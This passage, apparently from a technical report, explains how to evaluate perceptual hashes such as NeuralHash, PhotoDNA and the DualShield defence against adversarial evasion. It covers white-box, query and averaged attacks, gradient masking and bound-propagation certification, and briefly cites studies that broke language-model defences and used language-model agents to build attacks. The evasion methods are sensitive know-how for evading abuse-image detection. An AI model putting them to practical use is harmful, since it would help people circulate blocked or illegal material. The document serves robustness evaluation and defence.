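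| Steps | Third square | Sixth square | Seventh square | Bits flipped | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 to go | 20 to go | 5 to go | 0 | match |
| 5 | 7.5 to go | 12.5 to go | 2.5 to go | 0 | match |
| 11 | crossed | 3.5 to go | crossed | 2 | match |
| 13 | crossed | 0.5 to go | crossed | 2 | match |
| 14 | crossed | crossed | crossed | 3 | non-match |

This attack succeeds at an L-infinity budget of 14 and fails at 13. Yet the 13-level change described earlier succeeds, because it raises the third square by only 8, which keeps the average low enough for the sixth square to cross it. The attack's search was too crude to find that change, but its success rate alone would make the hash look robust.

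### Gradients, queries and substitutes

A gradient-based attack calculates how a small change to each pixel value would affect the objective. For a neural network, one backward pass computes this for every pixel, but the attacker needs white-box access. Many hashes end by rounding numbers to bits, which leaves no useful gradient, so the attack replaces that step with a smooth approximation, similar to the distances in the table.

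In a query-based attack, an attacker without access to the network can submit slightly different copies of an image and use their scores to estimate how to alter the image. If the system reveals only whether an image matched, the attacker can start from a heavily altered copy that already evades the match and gradually reduce the change, but this takes many more queries.

A transferred attack is built on a substitute hash and works when the target shares that hash's weaknesses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences of image classifiers, recommends trying all three approaches, because a defence that obstructs one may not obstruct another.

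The black-box test of DualShield uses a query-based attack, so its results don't cover transferred attacks. The limit of 1,500 queries also allows only a short search. Each estimate of a direction uses 32 random directions in opposed pairs, which takes 32 queries if that number includes both directions in each pair and 64 if it doesn't. The attack can therefore take about 46 steps at most, although the protocol allows 500. Carlini and colleagues note that black-box attacks on classifiers can need more than 100,000 queries.

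### Reporting success by budget and by image

An attack's success rate rises with its budget, the limit on how much the attacker may change an image. Two hashes with the same rate at one budget may differ greatly at a larger one. To show the rate across budgets, an evaluator can record the smallest successful perturbation found for each image, then plot the share of images whose perturbation is at or below each size.

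When an evaluation includes several attacks, the most useful figure is the share of images that at least one of them defeats, because an attacker needs only one method to work on a given image. Suppose three attacks each defeat 15 of the same 300 images (5%). The combined share can range from 5%, if all three defeat the same images, to 15%, if no image is defeated by more than one attack.

| Overlap between the attacks | Images defeated by at least one | Share |
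|---|---|---|
| All three defeat the same 15 | 15 | 5% |
| Each pair of attacks shares 5, and none is common to all three | 30 | 10% |
| No image in common | 45 | 15% |

The average over the attacks and the highest rate for any one attack are both 5% in every row. Only a count per image separates the three cases. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), a study of classifiers, reports the outcome of the more successful of two adaptive attacks as its main result. This is stricter than an average, but it would still give 5% here if the researchers choose the attack once for the whole test set.

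### DualShield's attack results

Sun and colleagues attacked 300 image pairs per hash at each of three L2 budgets (40, 90 and 180). Averaged over all hashes and budgets, DualShield reduced the success rate of white-box attacks from 98.6% to 11.8% and of black-box attacks from 20.6% to 1.3%. These averages don't give the success rate for any particular hash or budget.

| Hash with DualShield | White-box, 40 | White-box, 90 | White-box, 180 | Black-box, 180 |
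|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 0% | 1.7% | 60.0% | 13.3% |
| DINOHash | 0% | 2.7% | 39.3% | 0% |
| HybridHash | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| SSCD | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 17.7% |
| SimDINO | 0.7% | 32.0% | 98.3% | 0% |
| ViT2Hash | 0% | 0.3% | 35.7% | 0% |
| C-PDNA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C-PDQ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 0.09% | 4.6% | 30.8% | 3.9% |

The black-box attack never succeeded at budgets of 40 or 90. The white-box average of 0.09% at a budget of 40 comes from two successes in 2,400 pairs, both against SimDINO, a hash built on a pretrained image network. At a budget of 180, SimDINO has almost no protection left, so a platform that used it would learn little from the overall figure of 11.8%.

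The two CertPHash networks, C-PDNA and C-PDQ, have attack success rates of zero here, but C-PDQ also matched every unrelated pair in the collision test, and C-PDNA matched 5.65% of unrelated pairs. For any other hash, if an attack fails on all 300 pairs, its true success rate on similar images could still be as high as 1%.

Attacks that succeed at the larger budgets damage the picture. Sun and colleagues measured the damage with SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. For SimDINO, the score between the attacked copy and the published image fell from 0.78 at a budget of 40 to 0.43 at 90 and 0.21 at 180. Whether a badly degraded copy counts as a successful evasion depends on its use, since someone reselling a photograph needs a clean picture but someone spreading illegal material may not.

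For images already in circulation, which only the vote protects, white-box success is much higher.

| Average white-box success over eight hashes | 40 | 90 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting only | 25.5% | 45.1% | 60.8% |
| Full DualShield | 0.09% | 4.6% | 30.8% |

### Checks that expose a weak attack

Some defences stop an attack through gradient masking, which makes the attack's gradients useless even though successful perturbations still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found it in seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

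A few simple checks can reveal the problem.

| Expected result | What a failure suggests | DualShield's results |
|---|---|---|
| A larger budget never lowers success | The attack loses its way | Holds for all eight hashes |
| More steps never lower success, and doubling them adds little | The search is unstable or stopped too soon | All white-box attacks used up to 300 steps |
| A white-box attack does at least as well as a black-box attack | The gradients mislead the attack | Fails for SSCD at a budget of 180 |
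| An unlimited budget leads to success on almost every image | Someone applied the attack incorrectly | At the largest budget, white-box success ranged from 0% to 98.3% |

The DualShield results for SSCD show most clearly that a measured success rate can understate what an attacker could achieve. At a budget of 180, the black-box attack defeated 53 of 300 pairs, while the white-box attack defeated only 30. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the true white-box rate must be at least as high as the black-box rate. If both attacks used the same pairs, the black-box attack defeated at least 23 that the white-box attack missed, and together they defeated between 17.7% and 27.7%. Sun and colleagues attribute the lower success of black-box attacks to the attacker's lack of information, which fits the averages but not this SSCD result.

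Correcting the SSCD figure to 17.7% would raise the average at that budget by less than one percentage point. The bigger concern is that the same white-box attack produced the other low rates in the table and may have missed successful perturbations there too.

Passing this check is weaker evidence when the defence is random. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that a randomised image classifier kept 81.81% accuracy under a black-box attack and 76.63% under a white-box attack, and treats the lower white-box figure as a sign that the gradients were informative. But Carlini and colleagues warn that black-box attacks tend to do badly against randomised models, so a white-box attack can do better because the noise has weakened the black-box attack.

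The budget check needs a longer curve than the DualShield study provides. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L2 perturbation of about 443 can turn any 512×512 colour picture into uniform grey. A working hash would not match most references to that grey picture, so an evaluator could extend the curve to about 443 and expect attack success to approach 100%.

A stricter check is to plant a weakness and test whether the attack finds it. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of a defended classifier so that every test image had a successful perturbation within the budget. They then ran the attack from the original evaluation. In 11 of 13 published evaluations, the attack was too weak to pass. Later attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and they broke the other two themselves. They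 also tried random perturbations on each altered classifier, because a weakness that random guessing can find is too easy a test. A version for hashes would have to replace the match decision instead of a classifier's last layer, and for DualShield the planted perturbation would still have to succeed after the vote.

### Attacks on a defence that uses noise

Because DualShield's noise is fresh for every comparison, a gradient calculated from one noisy comparison may suit that noise and fail with the next. The usual remedy is to average over many samples at each step:

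estimated direction = (1/k) × [g(x + η₁) + g(x + η₂) + … + g(x + ηₖ)],

where x is the current copy, g is the gradient of the objective, and η₁ to ηₖ are k random noise patterns. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation.

The number of samples can change the result considerably. *DRIFT* (2025) describes a randomised defence for image classifiers, tested with 5, 10 and 20 samples per step. Going from 5 to 20 samples reduced accuracy by 5.82 percentage points at an L-infinity budget of 1/255, and by about 19 points at budgets from 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, 6.34 points of the drop came from the increase from 10 to 20 samples, so even 20 may have been too few.

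Sun and colleagues report averaging over noise when they harden the reference, with 16 samples per update, but they don't mention averaging when describing the white-box attack. They stop the attack as soon as it succeeds, then score the finished query under fresh noise. They don't specify whether the stopping rule uses a single comparison or the vote.

If the stopping rule uses a single noiseless comparison, many attacks may have stopped too soon. NeuralHash has 96 bits, so at a threshold of 20% a copy evades the match once 20 bits differ. If an attack stops at exactly 20, the copy is barely past the threshold, and noise could easily make a majority of comparisons match again. The test would then record a failed attack, although the attack had steps left and might have reached 30 bits.

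The perturbations used almost the whole budget, with average L2 norms of 39.3, 89.7 and 179.2. But a random starting point can fill the budget with noise that isn't aimed at the hash, and an attack that stops early may leave most of that noise in place. The results for unprotected hashes suggest that this happened. At a budget of 40, their attacked images had an SSIM of about 0.62 for all eight hashes, which would be expected if the perturbations were mostly random. The voting-only results appear to come from re-scoring these images, so they probably understate what an adaptive attacker could do.

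If the attack on the full defence also ignored the noise, the 11.8% measures resistance to an attack designed for a single comparison, not robustness to an adaptive white-box attack, which could succeed much more often. In a repeat of the test, the attack would average the gradient over noisy copies, apply the stopping rule to the vote, and increase the number of samples until its success rate stopped rising.

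Scoring the finished query under fresh noise is sound practice. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) found that results from a single random run of a defence were unstable. Re-scoring one attack's images over repeated runs made the defence look substantially more robust than first reported, because some of the original successes had depended on noise that happened to favour the attack.

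*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that even an attack that averages over noise meets new noise when the result is tested, so it behaves rather like a transferred attack. The new noise should matter less for DualShield, which decides by a vote over 100 copies and so cancels most of the randomness. With that many copies, the share of votes for a match has a standard error of at most five percentage points, so only queries close to an even split would get different decisions on different runs.

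### A dispute about realistic attackers

The workshop paper *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) disputes earlier findings that deployed hashes are easy to evade, arguing that those studies gave the attacker too much freedom. In its black-box tests on 100 images, an attack counted as successful only if, within 5,000 queries, it changed more than 30% of the hash bits while keeping the distortion below 0.1. The table gives the highest success rate among the six attacks tested, with two easier requirements for comparison.

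| Hash | More than 10% of bits changed | More than 20% | More than 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 64% | 10% | 1% |
| NeuralHash | 99% | 77% | 28% |
| PhotoDNA | 100% | 100% | 92% |

Their overall conclusion that the three hashes are notably robust doesn't fit the PhotoDNA result. They report that *Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023) reached 90% success against PhotoDNA with 30,000 queries and twice the distortion. In both studies, then, PhotoDNA was easy to evade in a black-box attack.

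The real disagreement is about PDQ. Madden and colleagues cite an earlier attack that succeeded on 73% of images at the same distortion of 0.1, but with up to eight million queries, 1,600 times their own query limit. The distortion limit isn't especially strict. If 0.1 is the root-mean-square change on a scale from 0 to 1, it corresponds to an L2 norm of about 89 at 512×512, close to DualShield's middle budget.

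An attacker's chances of making 5,000 queries depend on where the hash runs. A platform can limit uploads and block an account that submits thousands of near-identical images. But PDQ's code is public, so anyone can run it on their own computer without those limits. Prokos and colleagues considered proposals to scan images on users' devices before encryption, where an attacker might also be able to query the hash without limit. They concluded that existing hashes are probably not robust enough for that setting.

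The requirement to change 30% of the bits matters as much as the query limit. Madden and colleagues chose it because most pairs of different images differ by more than that. But an attacker only has to exceed the platform's match threshold. PDQ's documentation recommends a threshold of 31 bits, about 12%. At that threshold, the best attack in their study would have succeeded on between 10% and 64% of images. The 1% figure applies to a platform that treats images as matches when they differ by up to 76 bits. PhotoDNA's percentages are harder to interpret because Madden and colleagues treat its 144 numbers as 1,152 separate bits.

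Madden and colleagues tested only black-box attacks because companies keep the details of PhotoDNA and the current NeuralHash confidential. Later work has weakened the case for assuming that attackers lack the algorithm. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, published by Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel in March 2026, describes attacks that use a reconstruction of PhotoDNA. According to CyberInsider, the reconstruction produces the same hashes as the original on large collections of images, and Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the deployed version.

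Madden and colleagues also propose a defence that flips a random share of the hash bits. Flipping 10% reduced the best attack's success rate against PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%, and against NeuralHash from 28% to 2%. The PhotoDNA rate stayed at 27% when they flipped 20% or 30%, which is surprising if the noise stopped the attack.

They don't report an attack that averages over repeated queries. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), such an attack succeeded on almost 80% of images against one random-noise defence for classifiers and 70% against two others. Averaging should also work against random bit flips. If the flips were redrawn for each query, taking the majority value of each bit over five queries would cut the share of wrong bits from 10% to below 1%, but it would use up the query limit five times as fast.

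Random flips could also harm ordinary matching. If 10% of PDQ's 256 bits were flipped, even an unaltered copy would be about 26 bits from its reference, so at a threshold of 31, only about five more bits could change before the match was missed.

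## Why a low attack success rate does not cover the next attack

A successful attack on a perceptual hash proves a weakness that anyone can confirm by hashing the altered image again, but a failed attack shows only that one search, run for a limited time, found nothing. As Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. An attack success rate is therefore a lower bound on worst-case vulnerability, the share of images for which at least one permitted change breaks the match.

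### What the measured rate leaves open

Suppose an evaluator attacks a set of images with a budget of ε. For each image, let m be the size of the smallest perturbation that breaks the match, and let d be the size of the smallest one that the attacks found. Nobody knows m for most real hashes, but d can't be smaller than m. It follows that

(share of images with d ≤ ε) ≤ (share of images with m ≤ ε).

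A better attack can raise the attack success rate towards the worst-case vulnerability but never above it. If the matcher uses random noise, the evaluator also has to check that each successful attack still works with fresh noise.

The step-by-step attack on the eight-bit hash needed a change of 14 brightness levels (d) to succeed, although the smallest change that would have worked (m) was at most 13. At a budget of 13, the attack success rate for that image was therefore 0%, while its worst-case vulnerability was 100%.

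Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, describe the same problem for image classifiers. A high robustness score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and the standard test, a fixed set of four attacks, cannot show which. They combine attacks that each search for the smallest successful perturbation, and keep the smallest one found for each image. For perturbations measured by the sum of all pixel changes, their combination did at least as well as the standard test on 8 of 13 defences with 4,000 passes through the network, and on all 13 with 12,000. The defences were the same in both runs, so the improvement came entirely from the search. Even the best result across all the attacks in the collection is an estimate that a new attack could lower.

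An evaluator might stop an attack once extra steps no longer raise its success rate. That is reasonable evidence that the attack has reached its limit, but a different attack may have a higher one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes evaluations in which a better score on the attack's objective did not reliably bring it closer to success, so even a perfect search for the best score could fail. For the eight-bit hash, one such objective would be to push the seventh square as far below the average as possible. At a budget of 13, the best score flips only that square's bit, and two more bits have to flip before the match breaks, so running the attack for longer would not help.

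Lower bounds also can't show which of two hashes is stronger. If the same attacks defeat 5% of images for one hash and 10% for another, the first may still be weaker, because the attacks may suit it less well. Rankings also depend on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied it in the standard test, nearly every defence changed rank. In L2 tests on a collection of small photographs, 17 defences moved by at least five places.

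### New images, new changes and stronger searches

The difference between a test result and what happens later has three sources.

| Source of the difference | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| New images | The same attack works on a picture that was not in the test | More test images of the kind the platform handles |
| New kinds of change | Someone uploads a screenshot, but the suite contains only crops and compression | A wider attack suite |
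| Stronger search | A better attack succeeds within the budget already tested | Better attacks, or a proof that covers the whole budget |

Testing an attack on more images gives a better estimate of how often it would succeed on new images, but doesn't limit how often a different attack could succeed. For example, if an attack fails on every test image, going from 300 images to 30,000 lowers the binomial upper bound on that attack's success rate from 1% to 0.01%.

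The same formula can't reliably bound the chance that the next attack succeeds, because attackers don't choose attacks at random. They can study the defence first and use whatever works best against it. If ten known attacks all fail, the formula gives an upper bound of 26%, but this bound applies to the next attack only if that attack is a random draw from the same population as the first ten.

The chance of a collision among new images depends on what they show as well as how many there are. Using only images of human faces, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found several exact NeuralHash collisions between visibly different pictures after about 65,000 hash evaluations. If NeuralHash's 96-bit codes were evenly spread, finding one collision would take about 280 trillion evaluations. A collision rate measured on mixed photographs may therefore greatly underestimate the rate for a service that mostly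 handles portraits.

### A one-bit hash that resists noise

A hash with a single bit shows how a large random change can fail where a tiny directed one succeeds. This hash takes the 786,432 colour values of a 512×512 image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies each by a fixed weight. It adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total is above a cut-off, or 0 otherwise:

h(x) = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > c,

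where x₁ to xₙ are the colour values, w₁ to wₙ are the weights and c is the cut-off. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so moving the image a distance s in the direction of the weights changes the total by exactly s. No other change of the same L2 norm has a larger effect on the total.

Suppose the reference has a total of c + 1. The smallest perturbation that flips the bit then has an L2 norm just over 1 and points directly against the weights.

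Now suppose a tester adds independent Gaussian noise to every value, with a standard deviation of 0.04, or about 10 grey levels. This is the strongest noise on the DualShield study's list of ordinary edits. Its L2 norm is about 0.04 × 887, or 35. But most of the noise cancels out in the total, which changes with a standard deviation of only

0.04 × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) = 0.04.

To flip the bit, the noise would have to lower the total by 1, which is 25 standard deviations.

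| Change to the image | L2 norm | Effect on the total | Chance that the bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | About 35 | Typically 0.04 | About 3 in 10¹³⁸ |
| Directed change | Just over 1 | Just over 1 | Certain |

A tester could try noisy copies for a lifetime without seeing a failure, even though there is a change about one thirty-fifth the size of the noise that always causes one.

The directed change would also be very hard to see. If all the weights are the same size, it alters each value by less than a third of a grey level. An ordinary image file can't store a change that small, but an attacker could get the same effect by changing about 226,000 values by one level each. This raises the L2 norm of the change to about 1.9, which is still a nineteenth of the noise's norm.

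The difference grows with the size of the image. A random change spreads over as many independent directions as the image has values, so the part along any one direction is typically the change's L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values. That divisor is 2.8 for the eight-square image, where random guessing could do fairly well, and 887 for a 512×512 colour image.

Real perceptual hashes have many bits and respond to images in more complicated ways than this one, so noise may break them more easily. The example still shows why a good result on noise is weak evidence about attacks. Good results on compression and blur are weak evidence too, because although these changes aren't random in the same way, nobody chooses them to exploit the weights of a particular hash.

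*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) tries to make tests with random changes more cautious. It searches the allowed distributions of changes for the one that gives the lowest robustness, instead of assuming a particular distribution. The method is meant for background noise, sensor vibration and unsophisticated random attacks, and it complements tests against a directed attacker rather than replacing them.

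### Eight unprotected hashes under three tests

Sun and colleagues also tested their eight hashes without the DualShield defence. The table gives the share of matches that each kind of test broke. The two attack columns are averages over L2 budgets of 40, 90 and 180.

| Hash without DualShield | Ordinary edits | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 0.0% | 35.2% | 100% |
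| DINOHash | 0.5% | 15.6% | 100% |
| HybridHash | 0.0% | 22.0% | 100% |
| SSCD | 0.5% | 73.1% | 100% |
| SimDINO | 0.1% | 16.6% | 100% |
| ViT2Hash | 0.1% | 2.3% | 100% |
| C-PDNA | 0.8% | 0.0% | 94.2% |
| C-PDQ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.7% |

ViT2Hash did very well in the first two tests. It missed only one copy, a crop, across 150 images and seven kinds of ordinary edit, a rate of 0.1%. The black-box attack broke 2.3% of its matches, compared with 73.1% for SSCD, but the white-box attack broke every match for both. An evaluator who ran only the first two tests would rate ViT2Hash far above SSCD.

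At the smallest budget, the black-box attack broke none of ViT2Hash's 300 matches and the white-box attack broke all 300. The binomial bound puts the black-box attack's true success rate at 1% at most. The same calculation for the white-box attack shows that at least 99% of similar images can be altered to evade the hash within that budget. Both results are correct, but only the second describes the hash's weakness, which running the black-box attack on thousands more images would not have revealed.

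C-PDNA, the CertPHash network trained to imitate PhotoDNA, did worst of the eight on ordinary edits but tied for best against the black-box attack, which failed against it at all three budgets. The white-box attack broke 82.7% of C-PDNA's matches at the smallest budget and 100% at the other two.

The black-box attack may have failed because it starts from the unaltered image and relies on changes in the Hamming score. Yang and colleagues trained C-PDNA so that small changes to an image barely affect its output. If none of the attack's small trial changes flips a bit, the score stays the same and cannot guide the attack, as with the count of flipped bits in the eight-bit hash.

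The ordinary edits are at their mildest tested strength, while even the smallest attack budget allows visible damage. Part of the difference between the first and last columns may therefore come from the size of the change.

The two attack columns are easier to compare because both attacks had the same budgets and match threshold. However, the black-box attack searched only a small part of the perturbations its budget allowed, because its search was short and it built its perturbations from a 64×64 grey pattern, which has 4,096 values to adjust instead of 786,432.

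The white-box figures are lower bounds too. For six of the hashes, the attack succeeded on every image at a budget of 40, so the test doesn't show how much smaller a successful perturbation could be. For C-PDNA, the attack failed on 17.3% of matches at that budget, and the test can't show whether those images were safe or the attack missed a perturbation that would have worked.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) reports a similar pattern in networks that compare satellite images of the same place taken at different times. Optimised attacks caused failures that simple disturbances did not, and attacks built on one network were much weaker against another. The researchers warn that two evaluations with the same perturbation budget can represent very different risks. They also say that their own attacks don't cover every possible attack.

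### Kinds of change that nobody tested

A hash or classifier can do well against one kind of change and badly against another. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on attacks not used in training, including four new ones. They found that the defences they evaluated gave little robustness to these attacks, and concluded that the usual tests with L-infinity perturbations assess robustness only narrowly.

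Protecting a model against one kind of change can even make another kind more harmful. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found this for classifiers trained to resist elastic deformation, which bends a picture as if it were printed on rubber. Similarly, DualShield made SSCD much more resistant to L2 attacks but also made it miss far more cropped and rotated copies.

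Robustness to one kind of change sometimes carries over to others. *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) took classifiers trained against adversarial perturbations and tested them on two changes absent from that training, elastic deformation and covering part of the picture. On datasets with very similar categories, the training didn't help and sometimes reduced accuracy. On two datasets with broader categories, it helped against at least one of the changes. An evaluator therefore can't assume in advance whether robustness will carry over.

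One response is to test more kinds of change. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses 23 kinds, 12 of them deliberate attacks, on six collections of images. The researchers acknowledge that a gap remains between their tests and the real world.

Evaluators of perceptual hashes could also follow this work by hiding several kinds of change from the hash's developers. If the hash performs well on the known changes but badly on the hidden ones, its developers have probably fitted it to the test. Good performance on both is better evidence of general robustness, but the evaluator chose the hidden changes, and a future attacker may choose others.

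### Published defences that later attacks defeated

These gaps have often mattered for image classifiers. Athalye and colleagues defeated seven defences from 2018 while staying within the limits the designers had set. They could not weaken the claims for the other two defences they examined, both of which trained the classifier on attacked images. They left out two defences with proofs of robustness, so their results don't count against certified robustness.

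One of the defeated defences randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had tested it against an attack that averaged over a few random patterns, and the classifier kept 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed a stronger version that used many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of that kind, and accuracy fell to zero.

After 2018, researchers tested their defences more carefully. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences evaluated with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined 13 defences from three leading conferences, chosen before they knew how the attacks would turn out, and substantially lowered the measured robustness of all 13. Their attacks used well-known techniques and were simpler than those in the original evaluations, but worked better because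 they were fitted to each defence.

The table shows results for two of the 13, with perturbations of up to 8/255 on small photographs. Accuracy here is the share of images the classifier still handles correctly under attack.

| Defence | Accuracy in the first evaluation | Accuracy under a better attack |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly removing pixels and rebuilding the image | 35% | 15% |
| The same, with training on attacked images | 50% | 32% |
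| A classifier with detectors that reject suspicious images | 30% | 11% |
| The detectors used alone as a classifier | 55% | 37% |

For the defence that removes pixels, the main correction was to average the attack's direction over 40 random patterns at each step. The white-box test of DualShield may have the same fault of omitting this averaging.

The case of the detectors is more troubling for evaluators. Tramèr and colleagues write that the defence's designers seemed to have done everything right, and they at first expected the defence to resist their attacks. The fault was a poorly chosen attack objective, which wasted part of the perturbation on detectors that the attacker didn't need to fool. After they corrected it, more steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They still don't present their figures as final, because without a certificate their evaluation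 "will ultimately always be empirical".

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences of image classifiers that later analysis showed to be ineffective. This count doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many other defences would have survived the same scrutiny. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, defeated 12 recent defences of language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

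Building a good adaptive attack used to require an expert. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that it could not be automated, and *AutoAdvExBench* tests how far that still holds. The version presented at a 2025 conference reports that a group of language-model agents broke 37% of real-world classifier defences and 87% of simplified ones written as exercises. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are probably out of date. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms* (Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues, 2026) used language models to help search for new attacks on four deployed perceptual hash functions.

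Most of this record concerns classifiers, and it can't give the probability that a particular hash will fail. But it shows that careful researchers have often overestimated new defences, even when they tried to adapt their attacks to them. DualShield is so recent that other researchers have had little time to attack it. Many attacks on it had a success rate of zero, but that result would deserve more confidence if several independent teams had tried to break it and found the same.

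### Can evaluators assume a limited attacker?

People often reply that real attackers are much weaker than the ones in these studies. Most users who re-upload a blocked picture can't calculate gradients, don't have the platform's code and won't make thousands of queries. A platform may reasonably care more about these users than about a research team.

A low attack success rate supports a claim about limited attackers as long as the limits hold. In the test of unprotected ViT2Hash, an attacker with no access to the network, at most 1,500 queries and an L2 budget of 40 evaded none of 300 matches. That is useful evidence if a platform's attackers face those limits, but it gives only a lower bound on the success rate possible within them, because a different black-box attack could do better.

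An attack success rate also can't show whether the limits are realistic. The evaluator needs separate evidence for each one.

| Assumed limit | Evidence needed | When the claim lapses |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker doesn't know the hash function | A record of who has the code and where it runs | Someone leaks or reconstructs the function |
| The attacker can make few queries | Logs showing that the platform enforces the limit across accounts | The attacker can run the hash on their own computer |
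| The attacker has little skill | Studies of altered copies that people actually upload | An expert releases a tool that others can use |
| The attacker needs a clean picture | Knowledge of why people evade the hash | People accept visible damage |

PhotoDNA's algorithm was secret until Deryck and colleagues reconstructed it. They reported weaknesses in the hash, as did Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel. The black-box results of Madden and colleagues remain valid for an attacker who doesn't know how PhotoDNA works, but a platform can no longer assume that its attackers lack that knowledge.

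Limits on time and computing power need similar care. Athalye and colleagues argue that if an attack takes ten seconds against one defence and one second against another, the first defence isn't more robust. A platform might disagree if the extra time deters most of the people it wants to stop. To support that claim about deterrence, the evaluator would have to measure the time and computing power the attack needs and compare them with what attackers are willing to use.

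The attacker also has the advantage of acting last. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective perturbations that owners add to images, notes that an owner can't improve the protection after releasing the image. Robustness against uninformed attackers is therefore weak evidence of robustness against informed ones. The same applies to DualShield's hardened references, because a platform can't replace the copies people have already downloaded.

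Changing the hash function can be difficult too, because a platform that has kept only the hashes would need the original images to compute new ones. For known illegal images, it may have to ask another organisation to compute them. An attacker who discovers a weakness could use it until the new database is ready, so anyone making a claim that depends on the attacker being limited should state who will check those limits and how often.

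## Certifying a hash by bounding its outputs

If a neural network computes the hash, an evaluator can try to prove the hash's robustness by bound propagation. This method starts with the range of values each pixel could take under the permitted changes and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible output. If every hash in that range still matches, no permitted change can evade the match.

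### Interval bounds, layer by layer

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and usually adds a constant. Many networks then apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

Interval bound propagation tracks the lowest and highest values each number in the network could have. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has one number per layer, weights of 2, 3 and 4, and ReLU between the layers. The input can be anything from −1 to 2.

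| Step | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Input | −1 | 2 |
| Multiply by 2 | −2 | 4 |
| ReLU | 0 | 4 |
| Multiply by 3 | 0 | 12 |
| ReLU | 0 | 12 |
| Multiply by 4 | 0 | 48 |

The output must lie between 0 and 48. This range is exact, because an input of −1 gives 0 and an input of 2 gives 48.

When a layer combines several numbers, a negative weight swaps the ends of an interval, since the highest input then gives the lowest result. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, handle this by storing each interval as a centre and a radius:

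new centre = W × old centre + b,
new radius = |W| × old radius,

where W holds the layer's weights, |W| holds the same weights without their minus signs, and b is the added constant. For example, if x is 5 ± 1 and y is 4 ± 1, then 3x − 2y has a centre of 7 and a radius of 5, so it lies between 2 and 12.

For an L-infinity limit of 8/255, every pixel value starts with a radius of 8/255. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

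### Why intervals can be too wide

Suppose two numbers inside a network both equal x, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, so the output is always 0. Suppose also that x can vary by e in either direction. Interval arithmetic treats the two copies as if they could vary separately, so it pairs the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other and gives a range from −2e to 2e. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) calls this the dependency problem. In its example, x lies between 0 and 1, and the range for x − x is −1 to 1.

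*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes that the error can grow with each layer. For example, two inputs, x and y, might each vary by e. One layer computes x + y and x − y, and the next computes the sum and difference of those results, which are 2x and 2y. These can vary by only 2e, but the intervals allow 4e. Each further pair of such layers doubles the overestimate, so after 20 layers the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

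A range that is too wide is still valid, because it contains every output the network could produce. But it may also contain hashes that no permitted change can produce. If some of those fall outside the match threshold, the image gets no certificate even if it is safe.

### How linear bounds keep track of shared inputs

CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), bounds each number with formulas in terms of the input instead of two fixed values. In the subtraction example, both numbers have the formula x, so the difference is x − x = 0 and the error disappears. According to *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), using formulas eliminates the dependency error in networks that have only linear layers.

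ReLU isn't linear, so it needs an approximation. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) sets out three cases for a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u:

- If z is never positive, the output is exactly 0.
- If z is never negative, the output is exactly z.
- If z can have either sign, two straight lines enclose the output:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

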